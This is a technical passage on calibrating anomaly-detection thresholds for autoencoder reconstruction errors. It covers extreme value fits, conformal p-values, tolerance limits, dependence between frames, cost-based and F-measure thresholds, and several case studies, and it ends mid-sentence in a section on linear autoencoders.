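If the middle of the errors says little about the tail, one can fit a curve to the tail alone. Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published one of its central results in 1928, and after the North Sea flood of 1953 it served to work out dike heights that waves would almost never exceed. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, used it to set thresholds for anomaly detection. The method rests on a theorem about the amount by which values exceed a high cut-off t. For most of the usual distributions, whatever their shape lower down, this excess approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

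P(e − t > y, given e > t) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ measures the typical size of the excess, and the shape γ measures how heavy the tail is. The shape is positive for a tail like the Burr distribution's, zero for one like the Gamma's, and negative for a tail that ends at a finite value.

If N of n calibration errors lie above t, the chance that a new nominal error exceeds some higher value θ is N/n times the expression above, with y = θ − t. Setting this equal to ε and solving for θ gives the threshold:

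θ = t + (σ/γ) · [ (εn/N)^(−γ) − 1 ]

When γ = 0, the threshold becomes t + σ ln(N/(εn)). Siffer and colleagues estimate γ and σ by maximum likelihood. A higher cut-off t improves the approximation but leaves fewer errors to fit, and they use the 98th percentile.

On the Burr curve for Maguire and colleagues' nominal errors, where the Gamma thresholds were too low, the correct thresholds are 39.2 for a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% and 45.0 for 0.01%. A generalized Pareto curve matched to the Burr curve at its 98th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles gives almost the same thresholds, 39.2 and 44.8.

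That comparison assumes unlimited data. Siffer and colleagues start from about 1,000 observations, of which N = 20 lie above the 98th percentile. The standard error of γ is about (1 + γ)/√N, or 0.23, while γ itself is only 0.05. If the estimate of γ is one standard error too low, the 0.01% threshold is about 41, and the achieved rate on the Burr curve would be 0.05%, five times the target. If it is one standard error too high, the threshold is about 52, and the rate would be 0.001%, a tenth of the target.

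Siffer and colleagues tested the method on simulated normal noise with a target of 0.1%, and the threshold approached the correct value as more data came in. They then set a target of 0.01% on recorded internet traffic, where the detector caught 86% of the attack traffic with a false-alarm rate of just under 4%. That rate isn't directly comparable with the target, because the target applies to 50-millisecond windows and the measured rate to individual connections. In practice, they treat the target as a setting to adjust, and recommend values from 0.001% to 0.1% for these data.

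In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) monitored sensor readings from two European Space Agency missions. They used autoencoder reconstruction error for the first mission and a clustering score for the second. They set the cut-off at the 98th percentile, with a target of 1%, but warn that the target is "not a guaranteed false-positive rate". The detector wrongly flagged 2.3% of nominal readings in the first mission and 19.9% in the second.

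A poor fit in the tail is unlikely to explain these numbers. The target is 1% and 2% of the errors are above the cut-off, so the threshold falls in the middle of those errors, and a plain 99th percentile would have been much the same. A likelier cause is that the threshold adapts slowly to changes in the data. Alcarria and colleagues retrain every month, but each new threshold is 95% the old threshold and only 5% the new fit, so after a lasting change it takes more than a year to move halfway to its new level. Rare but harmless events may also have raised the rate. The second mission had 613 of them and the first had 78.

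### Conformal p-values

A different approach dispenses with curves altogether and counts. Let e₁, …, eₙ be the reconstruction errors of n nominal inputs that played no part in training. The conformal p-value of a new input x with error e(x) is

p(x) = (1 + number of eᵢ at least as large as e(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ ε. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses scores that are low for anomalies, so the inequality between scores in its p-value formula is reversed, but the method is the same.

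The guarantee follows from exchangeability, which means that reordering the data does not change their joint probability. If x is nominal, its error and the n calibration errors are n + 1 draws from one distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, the second largest and so on. The chance that e(x) is among the k largest is therefore k/(n + 1), and the chance that p(x) is at most ε is no more than ε. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or how the detector works, so the guarantee applies to reconstruction error as it does to any other score. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software library for the method, makes the same point.

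The rule sets θ to the k-th largest calibration error, where k is ε(n + 1) rounded down. For ε = 1% and n = 99, θ is the largest error. With fewer than 99 calibration errors, p(x) can't fall to 0.01, so the detector never raises an alarm.

The guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, while an engineer has just one. Bates and colleagues, using an earlier result, give the achieved rate for a single set as a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. For n = 99 and ε = 1%, the achieved rate averages 1%, but it is above 1% for 37% of calibration sets and above 2% for 14% of them. Even with 1,600 calibration errors, it is above 1.5% for about 3% of sets.

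Bates and colleagues therefore also derive adjusted p-values. These are valid for a single calibration set, with a confidence that the user chooses. They are valid for every ε at once, so the user may pick ε after seeing the data. The adjustment raises the p-values, so the detector flags fewer inputs. With 1,000 calibration errors and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046.

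### Tolerance limits and the number of nominal samples

An engineer who has fixed ε in advance can use a simpler and slightly sharper tool, the order-statistic tolerance limit, which goes back to Samuel Wilks in 1941. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, gives a short proof. Sort the n calibration errors and take the k-th largest as θ. Let q be the error that a share ε of all nominal inputs would reach or exceed. The achieved rate stays at or below ε whenever θ is at least q, which happens whenever at least k of the calibration errors are at least q. If the errors are independent, the number that reach q has a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability ε. So one picks the largest k for which

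P( Binomial(n, ε) ≥ k ) ≥ 1 − δ

The achieved false-alarm rate is then at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, meaning that at most a fraction δ of possible calibration sets would give a threshold so low that the rate exceeds ε.

The formula also shows when no such threshold exists. The most cautious choice is k = 1, the largest calibration error. It fails only if all n errors lie below q, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

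n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

At 95% confidence, ln δ is −3.0, and for small ε the denominator is close to −ε, so the requirement is about 3/ε.

| Target ε | Smallest n at 95% confidence | Smallest n at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These are numbers of independent nominal inputs. For a camera at 12 frames a second, one wrongly flagged frame an hour means a target of 0.0023%, and confirming that a threshold meets this target with 95% confidence takes about 129,000 independent frames. If frames must be two seconds apart to be independent, collecting that many takes about 72 hours of driving. SelfOracle's 124,638 training images represent about one hour of driving.

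Setting the threshold from the minimum of 299 errors reduces detection. The threshold is then the largest error, which for a Gamma distribution with shape 15 is typically 1.89 times the mean, compared with 1.70 times the mean for the exact 1% threshold. The false-alarm rate averages 0.33%, and some invalid inputs pass that the exact threshold would have caught. More data reduce this loss. With 1,000 errors the threshold can be the fifth largest, for an average rate of 0.5%, and with 10,000 it can be the 84th largest, for 0.84%.

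### Claims below that limit

A curve fitted to reconstruction errors gives a threshold for any target false-alarm rate ε, however few errors it was fitted to. SelfOracle's procedure would give a threshold for a 0.01% rate from 300 images, but that threshold would be based on ordinary errors and an assumption about how the tail continues beyond them.

If the assumption is right, this reduces the data needed. If the errors were exactly Gamma with shape 15, 299 of them would determine the shape to within about 8%. An estimate off by that much would give an achieved rate between 0.8% and 1.25% for a 1% target, without being as conservative as the largest-error rule. But 299 errors are too few to show whether the tail follows a Gamma or a Burr distribution. The generalized Pareto fit relies on a weaker assumption, since the theorem covers most distributions, but it still extrapolates, and 20 excesses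 determine the shape only roughly.

Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, describe such a threshold for safety-critical machines as "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". They ask engineers to check it on held-out data and to account for the choice of cut-off, the fit, the uncertainty in the parameters, dependence, and differences between calibration and deployment. Even with held-out data, confirming at 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.01% takes at least about 30,000 independent nominal inputs, even if none of them sets off an alarm.

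### Two comparisons of target and achieved rates

Deng tested the tolerance limit on images of manufactured parts. The first dataset covers three imaging methods. For each method, Deng ran three detectors on three random splits of the data, using 150 normal images for calibration and 200 others to measure the false-alarm rate. The target was 10% at 95% confidence, which makes θ the ninth-largest calibration score. The achieved rate, averaged over the splits, was between 4.8% and 6.8% for all nine combinations of detector and imaging method. The theoretical average is 9/151, or 6.0%, so the method was about as conservative as expected.

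Deng measured the false-alarm rate for the second dataset on 786 normal images of magnetic tiles. Two detectors, each tested on three splits, gave rates from 4.8% to 12.3%. The highest rate, 97 false alarms among the 786 images, is over the target. With these settings, about 3% of calibration sets should give a rate above 10%, so one of six rates above 10% is more than expected but weak evidence of a fault in the method. The tile images may also not be independent. Their file names contain group labels, and Deng could not establish whether these correspond to production batches.

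Deng had only 150 images, too few to support a 1% false-alarm target at 95% confidence. Even setting the threshold at the largest of 150 calibration scores would give only 78% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. The lowest target that 150 images can support at 95% confidence is 1.98%.

The detectors in these tests compare features from a pretrained image network with those of normal images, and none is an autoencoder. In a secondary check on the first dataset, Deng tested EfficientAD, which includes an autoencoder as one of its two branches, and the average rates were 5.0% to 8.5%. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so the limit should also hold for reconstruction errors, as long as the errors are independent and come from the same distribution as later ones.

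Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, a paper on monitoring data streams, tested extreme value thresholds instead. The scores come from a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves fitted to normal data, rather than an autoencoder. For each of seven public datasets, Asadi trained the model on 60% of the normal data, set the threshold from the scores of the same data, and measured the false-alarm rate on the remaining normal data. The table gives averages over five random splits. The training sizes are calculated from the dataset sizes.

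| Dataset | Features | Normal training points | Achieved at a 1% target | Achieved at a 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 3 | 33,900 | 0.96% | 0.01% |
| KDD-smtp | 3 | 57,100 | 1.06% | 0.07% |
| Mammography | 6 | 6,600 | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| Shuttle | 9 | 27,400 | 1.14% | 0.09% |
| Pendigits | 16 | 5,900 | 1.12% | 0.16% |
| Satellite | 36 | 3,000 | 1.78% | 0.38% |
| Optdigits | 64 | 3,000 | 4.13% | 1.21% |

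With a 1% target, the false-alarm rates on the first five datasets are close to the target. On Optdigits, a dataset of handwritten digits, the rate is four times the target at 1% and twelve times at 0.1%. Asadi attributes this to the difficulty of estimating a density in many dimensions. Calibration on training scores probably contributes, since a flexible model with 64 features and 3,000 points fits its own training data better than new data. The two worst datasets have the most features and the fewest points, so we can't separate these effects using the table. The splits are random, so changing conditions can't explain the excess false alarms.

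An autoencoder for camera images handles thousands of values per input, and its training errors may be just as far below its errors on new images. The gap depends on the network and the amount of data, and comparing the training errors with errors on held-out images would measure it.

### Dependence between frames

The curve fit, the conformal p-value and the tolerance limit all assume that the nominal errors are independent, or at least exchangeable, but errors on video frames are neither. If errors stay similar for two seconds, SelfOracle's hour of training data is equivalent to about 1,700 independent images. The lowest target it supports at 95% confidence is then about 0.17%, not the 0.0024% that its 124,638 images would support if they were independent.

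Deng advises calibrating on independent units. For a car, the unit could be a whole drive, and θ would be the largest error in any of the nominal calibration drives. With 299 independent drives, the engineer can claim at 95% confidence that at most 1% of nominal drives will contain a false alarm. With 29 drives, the claim is 10%. This works even if the frames within a drive are strongly dependent, and a false-alarm rate per drive is closer to what matters to the driver than a rate per frame. The threshold is higher, however, because it must exceed every error in a drive instead of the errors of most single frames. If the monitor uses a moving average, as SelfOracle does, θ should be the largest moving average instead of the largest single-frame error.

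Dependence between frames also weakens the usual ways of suppressing false alarms. If frames were independent, requiring three flagged frames in a row would cut a false-alarm rate of 1% to one in a million. When neighbouring frames have similar errors, the second and third flags usually follow the first, so the rate falls much less. Moon and colleagues, who monitor engines and transmissions, raise an alarm only if the score stays above the threshold for a sustained period, such as an hour of engine time, or exceeds it repeatedly over, say, 50 hours. This removes isolated spikes and allows a lower threshold, but a car that must hand over control before a crash can't wait that long.

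Combining p-values from many frames can raise the false-alarm rate above its target even if the frames are independent, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration errors. Bates and colleagues calculated the effect for Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values. When the test combines three times as many inputs as there are calibration errors, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes an actual rate of 20.5%. The effect is negligible when there are far more calibration errors than combined inputs.

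### Changed conditions

A threshold calibrated under one set of conditions can miss its target false-alarm rate under another. Junaid and colleagues' tunnel detector raised false alarms on 1.6% of the windows from a new plot with similar soil, but on 9.3% of those from another, irrigated plot within 300 metres of the training site. Recomputing the threshold from a fifth of the irrigated plot's survey lines lowered the rate to 4.2%. Retraining the autoencoder on that plot did not significantly reduce it further.

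Several causes can combine to make the actual false-alarm rate differ from its target. Sánchez Andreu (2026), in *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, re-examined the author's own earlier detector of faults in vibration records, which doesn't use an autoencoder but measures how far a record's features lie from those of records made early in a machine's life. The earlier version had set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of the early scores, for a stated common false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On later nominal records, the same kind of features gave rates of 0.05%, 0.5% and 16.6% in three test runs. The threshold had been set on the same data used to define the detector, and the 3,720 early windows came from only 120 records. Even 120 independent records would be too few to support a claimed rate below about 2.5% at 95% confidence. The later records may also have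 differed from the early ones because machines wear.

*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) lists statistical results for data that are not exchangeable. Oliveira and colleagues proved that the conformal method still works under many kinds of dependence, with a penalty added to the error rate, and Xu and Xie bounded the gap between the target and actual rates. These results require assumptions, such as that the influence of past values fades quickly enough, which an engineer would have to justify for the road in question.

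Other methods change the threshold over time. Zaffran and colleagues studied an adaptive version of the conformal method, which loosens the threshold after errors and tightens it after successes. Siffer and colleagues handle drift by subtracting a moving average of recent normal values and applying their threshold to the remainder. On magnetic field measurements from a satellite, this method followed the signal, but its upper threshold stayed too high after the first 8,000 minutes because it was still using peaks from an earlier period, when they pointed upwards.

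Reconstruction errors rise when the weather changes, but also when the camera fails or the car leaves the roads it was built for. An adaptive threshold that rises with the errors removes the false alarms caused by weather, but it also makes the detector miss camera failures and unfamiliar roads. These cases can't be distinguished from the errors alone, so a person or a separate sensor has to confirm that the new data are still nominal before anyone recalibrates the threshold.

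## False alarms against missed invalid inputs

Let f₀ be the density of reconstruction errors on nominal inputs and f₁ their density on invalid inputs. For a detector with threshold θ, the false-alarm rate ε is the area under f₀ to the right of θ, and the detection rate D is the area under f₁ to the right of θ. Calibration data are sampled from f₀ and give no information about f₁. For the same θ and ε, D can therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

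Engineers usually have no sample from f₁. *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation* (2021), on detectors for control systems, gives this as the reason for setting the threshold from the nominal case alone. The aim is to find the smallest threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate, because an arbitrarily high threshold would meet any false-alarm target but detect very little. A high threshold is even worse if the anomaly is an attack, because an attacker who stays just below it can do more damage.

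More nominal data would not solve the problem. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that under some conditions no method can learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs reliably. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves a related theorem for, roughly, the case where any number of separate regions of the input space can be divided in any way between nominal and out-of-distribution data. No method then works uniformly well, because a finite sample leaves some regions empty, and an empty region could contain either rare nominal data or out-of-distribution data. A detector therefore needs an assumption about invalid inputs. For reconstruction error, the assumption is that invalid inputs have larger errors than nominal ones.

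### The Neyman–Pearson test

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed which test has the highest detection rate for a given false-alarm rate ε. It flags an input when the ratio f₁/f₀ exceeds a constant set so that the false-alarm rate equals ε, where f₁ is the density of invalid inputs and f₀ the density of nominal inputs. Once the ratio is known, nominal data are enough to set the constant, but computing the ratio requires f₁.

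A common substitute is to flag inputs where the nominal density f₀ is low. This is the best test if f₁ is constant, meaning that invalid inputs are spread evenly over the input space. *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) avoids this assumption by adding an unlabelled sample that may contain some anomalies, such as a recording from normal operation. If a share π of that sample is invalid, its density is (1 − π)f₀ + πf₁. The ratio of this density to f₀ increases with f₁/f₀, so the best test for separating the unlabelled sample from the nominal one is also the best test for invalid inputs. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) develops the idea further. The method needs a recording that contains enough invalid inputs to learn from and whose nominal inputs resemble the calibration data.

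For reconstruction errors the ratio can be simple. Suppose nominal errors follow a Gamma distribution with shape α, and invalid errors follow one with the same shape and m times the mean. If r is the error divided by the nominal mean, then

f₁/f₀ = m^(−α) · exp( α r (1 − 1/m) )

For any m above 1 this grows with r, so flagging every error above θ is the best test based on the reconstruction error, and the best θ for a given ε doesn't depend on m. SelfOracle's rule is therefore optimal in this setting without knowledge of the invalid inputs, although the share of them it detects depends on m. If m is below 1, invalid inputs tend to have smaller errors than valid ones, so the rule flags the wrong tail. With a shape of 15, m = 0.8 and ε = 5%, it flags only about 0.4% of invalid inputs.

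### A worked example

Take SelfOracle's shape of 15 and invalid inputs with 1.5 times the nominal mean error. For ε = 1%, the calculation goes as follows.

1. As before, θ is 1.70 times the nominal mean. In units of the nominal scale it is 25.446, half of the chi-squared value of 50.892 in the University of York's *Chi-Squared Percentage Points*.
2. The invalid errors have the same shape and a scale 1.5 times as large. Measured in their units, θ is 25.446 / 1.5 = 16.964.
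3. For a whole-number shape, the upper tail of the Gamma distribution is a finite sum. With t = 16.964,

D = Σ e^(−t) tⁿ / n!, for n from 0 to 14

The sum is 0.284, so the detector catches 28% of the invalid inputs. For invalid inputs with twice the nominal mean, t is 12.723 and the sum is 0.703.

| Target ε | θ as a multiple of the nominal mean | Detection, invalid mean 1.5 times nominal | Detection, invalid mean 2 times nominal |
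|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.34 | 63% | 91% |
| 5% | 1.46 | 51% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.70 | 28% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 11% | 47% |

Lowering the target false-alarm rate ε from 5% to 0.1% removes 98% of the false alarms, but it raises the miss rate from 49% to 89% for the milder invalid inputs and from 14% to 53% for the others. An engineer could not tell from the nominal data which of the two detection columns applies.

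### Rare invalid inputs

Whether an operator can live with 432 wrongly flagged frames an hour, the result of a 1% rate at 12 frames a second, depends partly on how many of the flagged frames are really invalid. If a share π of all inputs is invalid, the share of flags that are correct is

πD / ( πD + (1 − π)ε )

Suppose one frame in 1,000 is invalid and the detector catches 77% of invalid frames with a 5% false-alarm rate. In an hour it flags 33 of the 43 invalid frames and about 2,160 nominal ones, so only 1.5% of its flags are correct. Catching every invalid frame at the same false-alarm rate would raise this to only 2%, because nominal frames are so numerous that false alarms would still far outnumber invalid frames.

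In the worked example with the milder invalid inputs, lowering ε from 5% to 0.1% raises the share of flags that are correct from 1% to about 10%, but the detector then misses almost nine in ten invalid frames. For invalid inputs whose mean error is twice the nominal mean, the share of correct flags reaches 32%.

These figures are counts of frames, but an operator experiences a run of flagged frames as one interruption. If false flags come in runs of two seconds, 432 flagged frames amount to 18 interruptions an hour. An invalid scene also lasts for many frames, so a monitor that misses most of them may still detect the scene.

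Some operators choose the false-alarm rate from the number of alerts their staff can review. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) gives the conditions under which a threshold of 0.001 on the tail probability flags exactly the most anomalous thousandth of the data. The rule fails when many events share the same score, which seldom happens with reconstruction errors. A limit of 12 wrongly flagged frames an hour means ε = 0.028%. At that rate, the detector in the worked example catches 6% of the milder invalid inputs and 36% of the others.

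### Thresholds from explicit costs

Fixing ε in advance avoids the question of what a miss costs. A cost-based rule answers it. If a miss costs c_M and a false alarm c_F, the average cost per input is

π · c_M · (1 − D) + (1 − π) · c_F · ε

This is lowest at the error where f₁/f₀ equals (1 − π)c_F / (πc_M). Call that number K. For the two Gamma distributions, the threshold as a multiple of the nominal mean is then

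θ = ( ln K + α ln m ) / ( α(1 − 1/m) )

The table applies the formula to the milder invalid inputs (m = 1.5), again with one input in 1,000 invalid.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | θ as a multiple of the nominal mean | False-alarm rate | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.14 | 0.03% | 6% |
| 100 | 1.68 | 1.2% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 1.22 | 19% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.76 | 83% | 99% |

A conventional 1% target is therefore about right if a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is ten thousand times as bad, minimizing expected harm means flagging most nominal inputs, so in practice the car shouldn't drive itself with this detector as its safeguard.

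The rule needs π, f₁ and the two costs. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) presents the Neyman–Pearson method as a way to avoid specifying prior probabilities, which are hard to know, and costs, which are hard or even impossible to assign. But choosing any point on the curve still involves a value judgment, and an engineer who picks ε = 1% has implicitly accepted some relative cost of misses and false alarms. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) illustrates this with a military case in which a false alarm might mean shooting down one's own pilot. Writing down even rough costs lets other people dispute them.

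### Thresholds from the best F-measure

To set DAIV's threshold, Dola and colleagues chose stand-ins for invalid inputs that had the same image dimensions as the valid data but showed different kinds of things. For handwritten digits (MNIST) they used pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), and for photographed house numbers (SVHN) they used small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). They computed the reconstruction probability of every valid and stand-in image, tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure.

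The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are invalid) and the detection rate. With k valid inputs for every invalid one in the pool,

F = 2D / (1 + D + kε)

Setting the derivative of the F-measure to zero shows that the best threshold lies where f₁/f₀ = k · D/(1 + kε). This is the cost rule with the pool's mixture in place of the real one and a false alarm weighted D/(1 + kε) times as heavily as a miss. When the two sets separate well, that weight is close to 1, so a miss counts as only slightly worse than a false alarm. Maximizing the F-measure also means assuming that invalid inputs are as common in use as in the pool.

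The threshold depends strongly on the choice of stand-ins. The next table uses Gamma distributions with shape 15 and a pool with equal numbers of nominal and stand-in inputs. The last column gives the detection rate if the invalid inputs encountered in use have errors 1.5 times the nominal mean.

| Mean error of the stand-ins (nominal = 1) | θ with the best F | False-alarm rate | Detection of stand-ins | Detection in use |
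|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 29% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1.36 | 9% | 90% | 61% |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.5% | 98% | 33% |

Stand-ins that are easy to detect give the best-looking results but the worst detection of subtler invalid inputs. The proportion of stand-ins in the pool also matters. If the stand-ins with a mean of 2 make up a tenth of the pool instead of half, θ rises from 1.36 to 1.62, the false-alarm rate falls from 9% to 1.7%, and detection of those stand-ins drops from 90% to 76%.

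Dola and colleagues report 0.3% false alarms and 1.4% misses when digits are the valid inputs and clothing images the invalid ones, and 2.4% and 6.2% when house numbers are valid and CIFAR-10 photographs invalid. The false-alarm rate here is a by-product rather than a chosen target, and it is eight times as high for house numbers as for digits. The miss rates were measured on clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, but the filter is meant to catch distorted digits from test generators, which probably look much more like valid digits than clothing does.

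The miss rates may understate the true rates even for photographs. Dola and colleagues chose the house-number network from several variants by its F-measure against CIFAR-10, and they describe no separate data for measuring the result. They also picked digits and house numbers because generative models trained on them don't have a known fault, in which a model trained on CIFAR-10 can rate house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images. When they repeated the procedure with PixelCNN++, another type of generative model, the miss rate fell to 0.6% for digits and rose to 10.7% for house numbers.

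Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much it matters to know the threat when choosing a threshold for a monitor meant to reject images that the network misclassifies. They used three image datasets, two network architectures and four monitoring scores, none of them a reconstruction error. The difficult images came from nine threats: three kinds of unfamiliar content, three kinds of image degradation (brightness, pixelation and blur) and three kinds of adversarial attack, which are small changes designed to fool the network.

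Dang and colleagues tuned each threshold on ordinary data alone, on ordinary data plus the threat the monitor would later face, on ordinary data plus the other eight threats, and on everything together. Tuning with the actual threat and ordinary data gave the best results. Adding the other eight threats instead did not make up for not knowing the actual one, and including the actual threat alongside those eight made no measurable difference. They conclude that when the threat is unknown, it is better to tune on ordinary data alone. However, their ordinary data included images that the network got wrong, so the tuning used real examples of what the monitor should reject. An engineer with only nominal inputs has no such examples of invalid inputs.

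In 116 of Dang and colleagues' 864 runs, maximising the plain F-measure also led to a threshold that rejected every image. A detector that flags everything has D = 1 and ε = 1, so F = 2/(2 + k). With four invalid inputs for each valid one, k is 0.25 and this useless detector scores 0.89. They fixed most of the problem by rebalancing the pool, or by maximising the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of valid inputs accepted, which doesn't depend on the ratio of valid to invalid inputs.

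They also compared tuned thresholds with the usual fixed rule, which accepts 95% of correct predictions. Tuning with the geometric mean scored better on measures that balance false alarms against missed invalid inputs, even when the tuning set contained only ordinary data. The fixed rule rejected fewer good inputs, by design. The result therefore supports tuning when the two errors matter about equally, but it is little help to an operator who can't tolerate more than 5% false alarms.

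### Wire measurements in a research reactor

Using real anomalies labelled by experts removes the need for stand-ins, but the other difficulties remain. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (Kgolobe, Bokov et al., 2026) uses data from SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. Before each operating cycle, staff insert copper wires into the fuel assemblies by hand, then measure the wires' radioactivity at 180 points to map the neutron distribution. A badly inserted wire gives a misleading profile. Experts labelled the profiles from 92 cycles as normal or abnormal, and a separate autoencoder for each of four assemblies was trained on the normal ones.

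Kgolobe and colleagues considered thresholds between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the reconstruction errors on normal inputs and chose the one with the best F-measure on the labelled cycles. Restricting thresholds to this range caps the false-alarm rate at about 10%.

| Assembly | Place in the core | θ | Mean error of abnormal profiles | Share of flags that were correct | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
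| D5 | centre | 0.109 | 0.121 | 89% | 73% |
| E6 | centre | 0.087 | 0.130 | 89% | 57% |
| B3 | edge | 0.068 | 0.085 | 69% | 56% |
| H3 | edge | 0.066 | 0.064 | 67% | 50% |

The detector misses between a quarter and a half of the abnormal profiles. At H3 the threshold is higher than the average error for abnormal profiles. Fewer neutrons reach the edge of the core, so measurements there are noisier, and normal and abnormal profiles overlap more. At E6 the average error for abnormal profiles is 1.5 times the threshold, but the detector still misses 43% of them, which suggests that a few extreme profiles pull the average up.

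The mixture is more realistic than DAIV's because its abnormal profiles really occurred, in 16 to 31 of the 92 cycles depending on the assembly. But these numbers are small, and Kgolobe and colleagues describe no separate set of abnormal profiles for checking the chosen threshold. The false-alarm rate may also not hold on new cycles. For D5, 57 of the 67 normal profiles were training data, and the mean error rose from 0.069 on those to 0.095 on the four most recent normal cycles.

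### Fabric inspection

*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (Hossen, Mistry and Kamal, 2026) shows how far apart a threshold set for false alarms and one set for misses can be. The system checks knitted fabric for holes, oil spots, stray yarn and thread errors, and runs on a computer that a small mill in Bangladesh could afford. A small autoencoder trained on defect-free fabric screens every image, and a larger network locates defects only in the flagged ones.

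They first computed θ = 0.0189 as the 99th percentile of the reconstruction errors on held-out normal images. That threshold should raise about two false alarms on the 229 defect-free images in their benchmark, but they never tested it. All their results use θ = 0.00245, a value 7.7 times lower that they chose on the benchmark to catch defects. It flagged all 20 defective images and 113 of the 229 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 49.3%.

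About half of the good images exceed 0.00245, so that value is close to the median normal error, and the 99th percentile, 0.0189, is almost eight times the median. The same ratio is 1.7 for a Gamma distribution with shape 15 and 6.6 even for an exponential distribution. Either the errors on normal fabric vary very widely or the benchmark images differ from the calibration images. The calibration set was also small, with about 80 images. Its 99th percentile depends almost entirely on the largest one or two errors, so a single odd piece of fabric could have produced 0.0189.

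The share of images that the screen passes on to the larger network follows from the same quantities as before:

p = πD + (1 − π)ε

When 8% of the images are defective, the fraction flagged, p, is 0.534, and 85% of the flagged images are false alarms. If 1% were defective, p would fall only slightly, to 0.499, and about 98% of the flagged images would be false alarms.

A false alarm takes only about 42 milliseconds of the larger network's time, while a miss sends faulty cloth onward, so a low threshold is reasonable, within limits. Based on the measured times, screening saves computation only while the false-alarm rate stays below about 56%. A plain autoencoder without Hossen and colleagues' modifications had a rate of 61% at the same θ and would have used more computation than it saved. Hossen and colleagues estimate that a 1% rate would cut computation by 45%, compared with the 5% they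 achieved, but only if the higher threshold still caught every defect, which they did not check.

Detecting 20 out of 20 defects is a weak result because Hossen and colleagues chose θ on the images used for scoring, as they acknowledge. They give a 95% interval for the detection rate of 83% to 100%. The lower end holds despite the way they chose θ. All 20 defects have errors above θ, so θ lies below the smallest of those errors, and the argument behind the tolerance limit for false alarms can be applied to missed defects. If the defects are independent, the chance that θ misses more than 17% of similar defects is at most 0.83²⁰, or about 2.5%. On average, up to one new defect in 21 would have a smaller error than any of the 20.

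The sample sizes for false-alarm claims also apply to claims about misses, so claiming at most 5% misses at 95% confidence takes 59 independent defective images, all of them flagged. The claim would cover only the kinds of defect in the sample. Hossen and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 benchmark images showed each kind, but oil spots make up two-thirds of the labelled defects in their full dataset.

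## Why some invalid inputs are reconstructed well

Every threshold so far flags large reconstruction errors, so it can catch only invalid inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. Training doesn't guarantee that it will reconstruct them poorly, because training lowers the error on nominal data without penalizing good reconstruction of other inputs. For the simplest kind of autoencoder, some inputs very far from the nominal data provably have an error of exactly zero.

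### The linear case

Let the nominal inputs be vectors of D numbers, shifted so that their mean is zero. A linear autoencoder multiplies an input by one matrix to get a code of Z numbers, then multiplies the code by another matrix to get the copy. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik showed in 1989 that, with the best possible weights, the two steps together project the input onto the Z directions along which the nominal data vary most. Let V be the matrix whose columns are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Then VᵀV is the identity matrix, and the copy is

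x′ = V Vᵀ x

Now take any list c of Z numbers and form the input a = Vc. Its copy is

a′ = V VᵀV c = V c = a

so its error is zero. The argument holds for every c. Multiplying c by a million moves a a million times farther from the nominal mean, and the error stays at zero. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, give this proof, which goes back to work by Bourlard and Kamp in 1988, and extend it to networks with offset terms.

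Two dimensions are enough to see the consequence. Suppose nominal inputs are pairs (x₁, x₂) scattered along the line x₂ = x₁. Their positions along the line have standard deviation 1, and their distances from it follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. With a code of one number, the copy of any input is the nearest point on the line, whose two coordinates both equal (x₁ + x₂)/2. The mean squared error is therefore

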